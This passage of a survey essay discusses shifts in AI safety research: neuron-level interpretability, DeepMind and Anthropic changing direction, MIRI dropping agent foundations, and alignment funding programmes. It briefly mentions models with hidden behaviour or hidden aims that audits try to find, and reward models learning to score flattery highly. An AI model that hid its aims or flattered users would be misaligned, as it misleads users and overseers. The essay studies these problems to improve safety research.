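Part of this difference may come from how researchers decide what counts as one job. One neuron at first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as natural growth, but a generous reader can find a connection between almost any two things. Cammarata accepts that the 90% depends on the chosen threshold and calls the essay a working hypothesis. A more demanding test is whether someone can use a neuron's description to predict when it will fire. Tigges, Kowal and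 colleagues ran such tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) and concluded that neurons are predictable and easy to describe concisely. They and Cammarata work at Goodfire, which would benefit commercially if networks were readable.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. For example, one neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the Gospel of John and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time.

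Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. These results are respectable for a method that needs no extra training, but a simple classifier is usually a better starting point for a researcher who has labelled examples.

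Readable neurons would not be enough to rule out hidden aims either. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so if 2–4% of their positive and negative sides are unexplained, something could be hiding in any of about 65,000 to 130,000 sides. The connections between readable parts can also mislead researchers. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, note that two parts can have a strong connection even if they are never active together, so the connection looks important but does nothing useful. Their study shows that in August 2026 some researchers at Anthropic were still trying to read a network like a computer program, though in a model with only one layer.

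The return to neurons therefore weakens one reason for abandoning the ambitious goal, but it doesn't show that DeepMind was wrong to change direction in 2025. The team did so largely because of the lack of useful results, and research on neurons has not yet produced a success as striking as the one with Sonnet 4.5. AI agents may make the ambitious goal more practical, because they can study far more neurons than any human team could. If an agent can describe a neuron for ten cents, describing every neuron in Qwen3-32B would cost about $160,000.

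The neuron research also suggests that interpretability had more portfolio risk than it seemed to, because SAEs, transcoders and most of their variants relied on the same assumption, that neurons were too jumbled to study directly. If that assumption was mostly wrong, much of the field spent several years building tools to untangle networks that could have been studied through their neurons.

### A correction or a second bandwagon

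So far the change looks mostly like a correction, although it can be hard to tell whether two companies are responding to the same evidence or following each other. DeepMind's decision was not independent of Anthropic's work, since its main example came from Lindsey's group and Lindsey commented on a draft of the announcement. One of the lead researchers on NLAs had also worked with Nanda on the study that tested SAEs on 113 datasets. But both teams gave specific reasons that outsiders can check. Several groups had found that simple methods outperformed SAEs, and by 2026 Anthropic had real incidents to investigate.

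The new direction could still turn into a bandwagon. Nanda mentors many newcomers, and Anthropic employs more interpretability researchers than almost anyone else, so students will notice what both teams now value. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code, along with trained NLAs for popular open models, which makes follow-up papers much easier to write. Many of those papers could report slightly better reconstruction, a score from which researchers learned very little about SAEs.

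Both companies also expect the first dangerous systems to resemble today's language models. If they are wrong, their new tools could all fail at once, though many of the older ones would probably fail too. It helps that Goodfire and some researchers at OpenAI are still looking for deeper explanations and trying to understand whole networks. With two large teams doing practical work alongside them, the field is more varied than it would be if nearly everyone trained SAEs.

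The first paper on NLAs compared them with other tools in an audit, whereas comparisons this broad took well over a year to appear for SAEs. An early sign of a new bandwagon would be a run of papers that drop such comparisons, particularly with the alternative that needs the fewest resources, which is using one language model to guess another's reasoning from the text of a conversation.

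## Approaches that stayed small, and whether interpretability displaced them

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both kept their interpretability teams when they changed direction, but the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) parted with its team in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, in 2024. The team was the best known in a field that had once been central to AI safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the source of the three-conference counts given earlier, lists only 27 papers on agent foundations since 2019, compared with 657 on interpretability. Interpretability does not seem to have caused this decline, since MIRI had begun to move away from agent foundations several years before interpretability started to grow rapidly.

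### What MIRI studied, and why it stopped

Abram Demski, formerly on the MIRI team, works on "tiling agents", the problem of finding the conditions under which an AI system that rewrites its own code or builds a successor will preserve its safety properties in the new version. The successor may be more intelligent, so the first system can't check it by predicting everything it will do. Demski writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the first system has to trust its successor on general principles, such as an understanding of its goals.

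Even a simple version of this problem is hard. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove from certain axioms that an action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor, the agent has to show that anything provable from those axioms is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules this out if the axioms are consistent, because they can then prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements they can already prove. So the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, at least not this way.

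MIRI's founders started it in 2000 to build AI smarter than people as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013, then switched its main effort to new, engineering-heavy projects in 2017. In 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the new projects had "largely failed". MIRI kept supporting the agent foundations team but did not try to enlarge it.

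In early 2024 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, and in June it announced that the team would leave to work independently. According to MIRI (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both. Later that year MIRI (2024) reported that it had reserves for about two years, so a shortage of money was not the immediate reason for the split.

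Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the new strategy. She thought that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulators.

### Four explanations for the decline

The best documented explanation is that MIRI's leaders came to doubt that any technical alignment research would succeed quickly enough. In a poll in late 2023, most of MIRI's researchers expected AI with general human-level abilities within ten years. The leaders turned to campaigning for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, which did not benefit interpretability. The timing also counts against interpretability as the cause, since MIRI moved its main effort elsewhere in 2017, three years before Chris Olah's group published the work on circuits in image networks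 that launched mechanistic interpretability. But the leaders' loss of confidence does not explain why no other employer took over the team.

The arrival of capable language models offers a better explanation for the shift away from theory. Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic, defended the early theoretical work in an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with safety researchers from 2023 and early 2024. He thought theory had been the best option when there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but that once there were, the best work was all empirical. If he is right, many kinds of experimental work should have grown at the same time, and red-teaming, alignment training and evaluations did expand along with interpretability. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* adds that companies and governments want answers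 soon, which also favours applied work.

Interpretability may still have attracted people who would otherwise have chosen theory. *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* argues that people copy those who are visibly doing well, and that interpretability researchers have more money, more confidence and a faster-growing group of colleagues than those who do "careful philosophy and math". An organiser of AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers, recalled a surge in teams working on mechanistic interpretability in 2021. This explanation is plausible, especially for students, but the organiser did not say what those teams would otherwise have worked on, and newcomers could have copied successful people in any growing area.

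The paper count is also low because machine-learning conferences never suited the subject. *Agent foundations*, an essay by a researcher in the area, describes the work as an attempt to understand a real phenomenon using almost entirely mathematical methods, before anyone is sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. Reviewers who expect an experiment will not find one, and they may not find a finished theorem either. MIRI also kept some of its research secret, which Demski now thinks slowed the work by depriving it of feedback. The count of 27 papers is therefore a poor measure of how many people worked on agent foundations, and it isn't evidence of a decline unless the count was once much higher.

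These explanations are compatible. Loss of confidence explains MIRI's decision, and the arrival of language models probably explains most of the shortage of other jobs and new recruits. Interpretability benefited from that shift, but so did several other areas.

### Rising, absorbed and faded directions

The 2026 history of AI safety cited earlier for grant totals sorts research directions into three groups. Interpretability, evaluations and AI control are rising. Mainstream machine learning has absorbed others, such as reward modelling. Agent foundations and early philosophical work on global risks have faded. The distinction is useful because a direction can disappear from discussions of AI safety while its methods spread widely.

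Part of the evidence for displacement comes from a table of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including papers, grants and the founding of organisations. The number of events in foundations and strategy hardly changed, with six out of nine up to 2013 and about five out of 82 from 2024 onward. Their share fell from 67% to 6% because everything else grew. According to the history, event counts show how much its author collected rather than how much happened, and the collection is far more detailed for recent years. The only event listed for agent foundations after 2021 is MIRI's departure from the research.

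Evaluations attracted the $97 million in grants mentioned earlier, but the three-conference classification has only 55 papers on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes account for $56 million of that funding. Those are announced budgets for five and four years respectively, so much of the money had not been spent by the end of 2025, and some of it may go to other work. Governments mostly want to know what a new model can do, and evaluators can tell them in a report without publishing at a conference.

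Some safety researchers had argued for this shift. Ajeya Cotra, one of the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, thought that tests of a model's behaviour could provide up to 85% of what safety needed. She thought people favoured interpretability because they hoped a breakthrough could provide 100%, but she doubted there was time for one.

In reward modelling, people compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that score well. The last event under that name in the 2026 history dates from 2017. The direction continues in the training from human preferences described earlier, so the lack of later events doesn't mean it was abandoned.

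Absorption is a success for the method, but it can leave no one clearly responsible for the method's safety problems. For example, if people tend to prefer flattering answers, the reward model will learn to score flattery highly, and customers who enjoy the flattery are unlikely to complain.

### What would count as displacement

Displacement could happen in three ways: researchers could leave one area for another, applicants could choose a topic they otherwise would not have, or funders could cut one area to pay for another. There is little evidence on each, and most of it does not suggest that interpretability was the cause.

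The direct evidence covers a handful of researchers. MIRI's team left to continue its own work, and Demski wrote in August 2024 that people inside and outside MIRI had advised against switching to something else. He had no new funding then and was asking readers for donations. He now supervises fellows in agent foundations at MATS. The conference classification counts papers and the 2026 history counts events, so neither can show whether people moved. A proper test would follow everyone who worked on agent foundations before 2020, including those who wrote only blog posts, and record what they were doing five years later.

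The recollection about AI Safety Camp is suggestive evidence about applicants, but the records of a fellowship programme such as MATS would be much better. MATS applicants first choose broad tracks, then apply to particular mentors. The theory track includes both agent foundations and the theory of interpretability, so some applicants face almost exactly the choice in question.

Suppose applications for agent foundations fall from 60 to 40 in a year, while those for interpretability rise from 200 to 400. These totals don't show whether interpretability drew applicants away from agent foundations, but applicants' second choices could help. If 20 of the new interpretability applicants name agent foundations as their second choice, displacement could explain the whole fall. If nearly all the new applicants name evaluations or red-teaming, interpretability is mainly competing with other experimental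 work.

Limited fellowship places could also cause displacement, since accepting another interpretability researcher may mean turning away a theorist. But many fellowships leave places unfilled, even though some admit under 3% of applicants. The supply of suitable mentors probably limits admissions more than the number of places does.

The evidence on funding is clearer, because grants labelled as interpretability total roughly $1 million, less than two months of MIRI's budget of about $7.5 million a year. Charities can't have defunded agent foundations to pay for grants that small. When MIRI stopped funding its agent foundations team, that money became available for policy and communications.

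OpenAI's Superalignment team is a second example of research losing out to something other than interpretability. The team worked on supervising AI systems more capable than people, and in 2023 OpenAI promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. It broke up in May 2024 after its two leaders left. MIRI reported at the time that one of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By his account, the team competed mainly with OpenAI's product work.

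Companies spend far more on interpretability than charities do, so displacement is more likely inside the companies. If Anthropic had not built a large interpretability team, it might well have hired more people for scalable oversight or AI control, which need similar skills, but it would be unlikely to have hired many logicians. Interpretability has probably displaced some related experimental work, though measuring how much would require internal budgets and hiring plans.

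A related worry is that safety researchers neglect long-term solutions of every kind. *PSA*, a post from June 2026, originally claimed that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. Its authors later called the original title unnecessarily provocative and accepted that much of the field was pursuing the same goal indirectly. A reply to *PSA* estimated that a few hundred people did direct alignment work, and counted mechanistic interpretability among the relevant techniques. But it agreed that incremental improvements had received much more investment than methods that would keep working however capable AI became. If so, cutting funding for interpretability could still leave long-term work neglected, unless funders moved the money to that work.

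### Attempts to spread the effort

The most deliberate attempt to broaden the field is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. When it published its research priorities, UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the safety community "currently underrates". The call for proposals, which CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement* (2025) reproduces in French, lists eleven areas:

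- information theory and cryptography
- complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
- cognitive science
- interpretability
- the design and evaluation of benchmarks
- methods for post-training and for eliciting a model's abilities
- experiments on monitoring and red-teaming

UK AISI's alignment research fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of the total. By February 2026, new backers had raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund therefore averages £450,000 per project.

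The projects are varied. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and whether making it forget some things would help control it. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could help developers predict what kind of model they will get. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another part, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

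Some of the theory UK AISI wanted is close to agent foundations. It noted that most interpretability work is empirical, so researchers have to extrapolate from past models to future ones. It asked for a better understanding of how limits on computing power affect what an agent will do. A complexity theorist could work on this problem without knowing MIRI's work, so parts of agent foundations may survive under other names, as reward modelling did.

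UK AISI also acknowledged that its list of alignment questions was biased toward scalable oversight and debate, because its staff and collaborators had concentrated on those areas. Even funders who want variety have to rely on people who know some subjects better than others.

Keeping the new recruits may be harder than attracting them. UK AISI told applicants in *Our priority research areas* to expect another round in summer 2026, but later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it still expected to run other academic grants. An economist who spends two years on alignment and then finds no further funding can easily go back to economics.

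Other funders have mostly supported narrower programmes:

| Funder or programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA, a British research agency (announced 2024) | £59 million | Safeguarded AI, which seeks mathematical guarantees about AI systems |
| Open Philanthropy (2025) | $40 million | A call for proposals on technical AI safety |
| The Alignment Project (2025–26) | £27 million | Alignment and control, across many disciplines |
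| AI Safety Fund (second round, 2025) | Over $5 million | Mostly evaluations of biological, cyber and agent risks |

The Alignment Project launched with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, which also estimates that Open Philanthropy gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The project's later total of £27 million (about $36 million) is therefore large for the field. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the AI Safety Fund chose its projects from over 100 proposals. The fund adds less variety than the Alignment Project, because governments were already paying for evaluations.

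Researchers from different countries have also tried to agree on priorities. The Singapore Consensus of 2025 grouped technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. These categories can help a funder notice a gap. But interpretability could fit under all three, so the field could cover every category and still have most of its researchers working on interpretability.

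### Is safety research too insular?

A small community whose members read the same websites and apply to the same funders could easily move into one approach together. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, eight of the 17 interviewees said the field was too insular, and four said its members did not think independently enough. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people were deferring to others "when they don't even realize" it. Two wanted more contact with universities, because safety researchers often published on web forums, where their work received less peer review. The sample was not representative and included nobody from MIRI, which several interviewees criticised.

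Celia Ford made the case at greater length in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer. She argued that researchers worried about existential risk had escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but had perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Her criticism did not come entirely from outside the field, since Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, which is also the largest charitable funder of AI safety.

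Readers of Transformer replied that the picture was a few years out of date. They said that training programmes now recruit well beyond the original community, most MATS fellows publish at a main conference, and UK AISI has worked hard to involve traditional academics. One reader doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Another partly agreed with Ford. This reader wanted safety research to move as fast as possible and expected more open sharing to speed it up, but accepted that work without peer review loses the legitimacy academia would give it.

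The conference data support the first reply, since most of the recent growth in safety papers came from people with no known connection to a safety organisation. But specialists and outsiders could publish at the same conferences while ignoring each other's work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* suggests testing this by checking whether papers from safety organisations cite independent ones. The two groups may also mean different things by safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed a wider academic literature and found that its most prominent themes were safe reinforcement learning, adversarial attacks and adapting models to new kinds of data.

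The organiser of a safety programme who replied to Ford was more critical. They said the field was too eager for quick progress and that leading interpretability researchers at AI companies were unwilling to map the limits of their methods. The charge of unwillingness is hard to sustain after DeepMind's negative results on SAEs and Anthropic's admission that complete explanations had proved difficult. The charge of haste is fairer, given how long it took anyone to compare SAEs with simple methods. Peer review might not have brought that comparison sooner, though, because reviewers who accepted the usual scores would have approved papers that improved those scores.

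Other critics want outsiders to help choose the problems as well as check the answers. *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field has traditionally excluded the public by design. Involving social scientists and the public could widen the range of problems studied but would not necessarily help the small technical approaches.

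Greater openness could even hurt agent foundations. Nine interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* complained that AI safety relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments, and machine-learning academics tend to reward experiments. A closed community might have kept more people on agent foundations, with less outside pressure to show that the work was useful. The Alignment Project partly avoids this problem by recruiting mathematicians, economists and complexity theorists, who can judge theoretical work without expecting an experiment.
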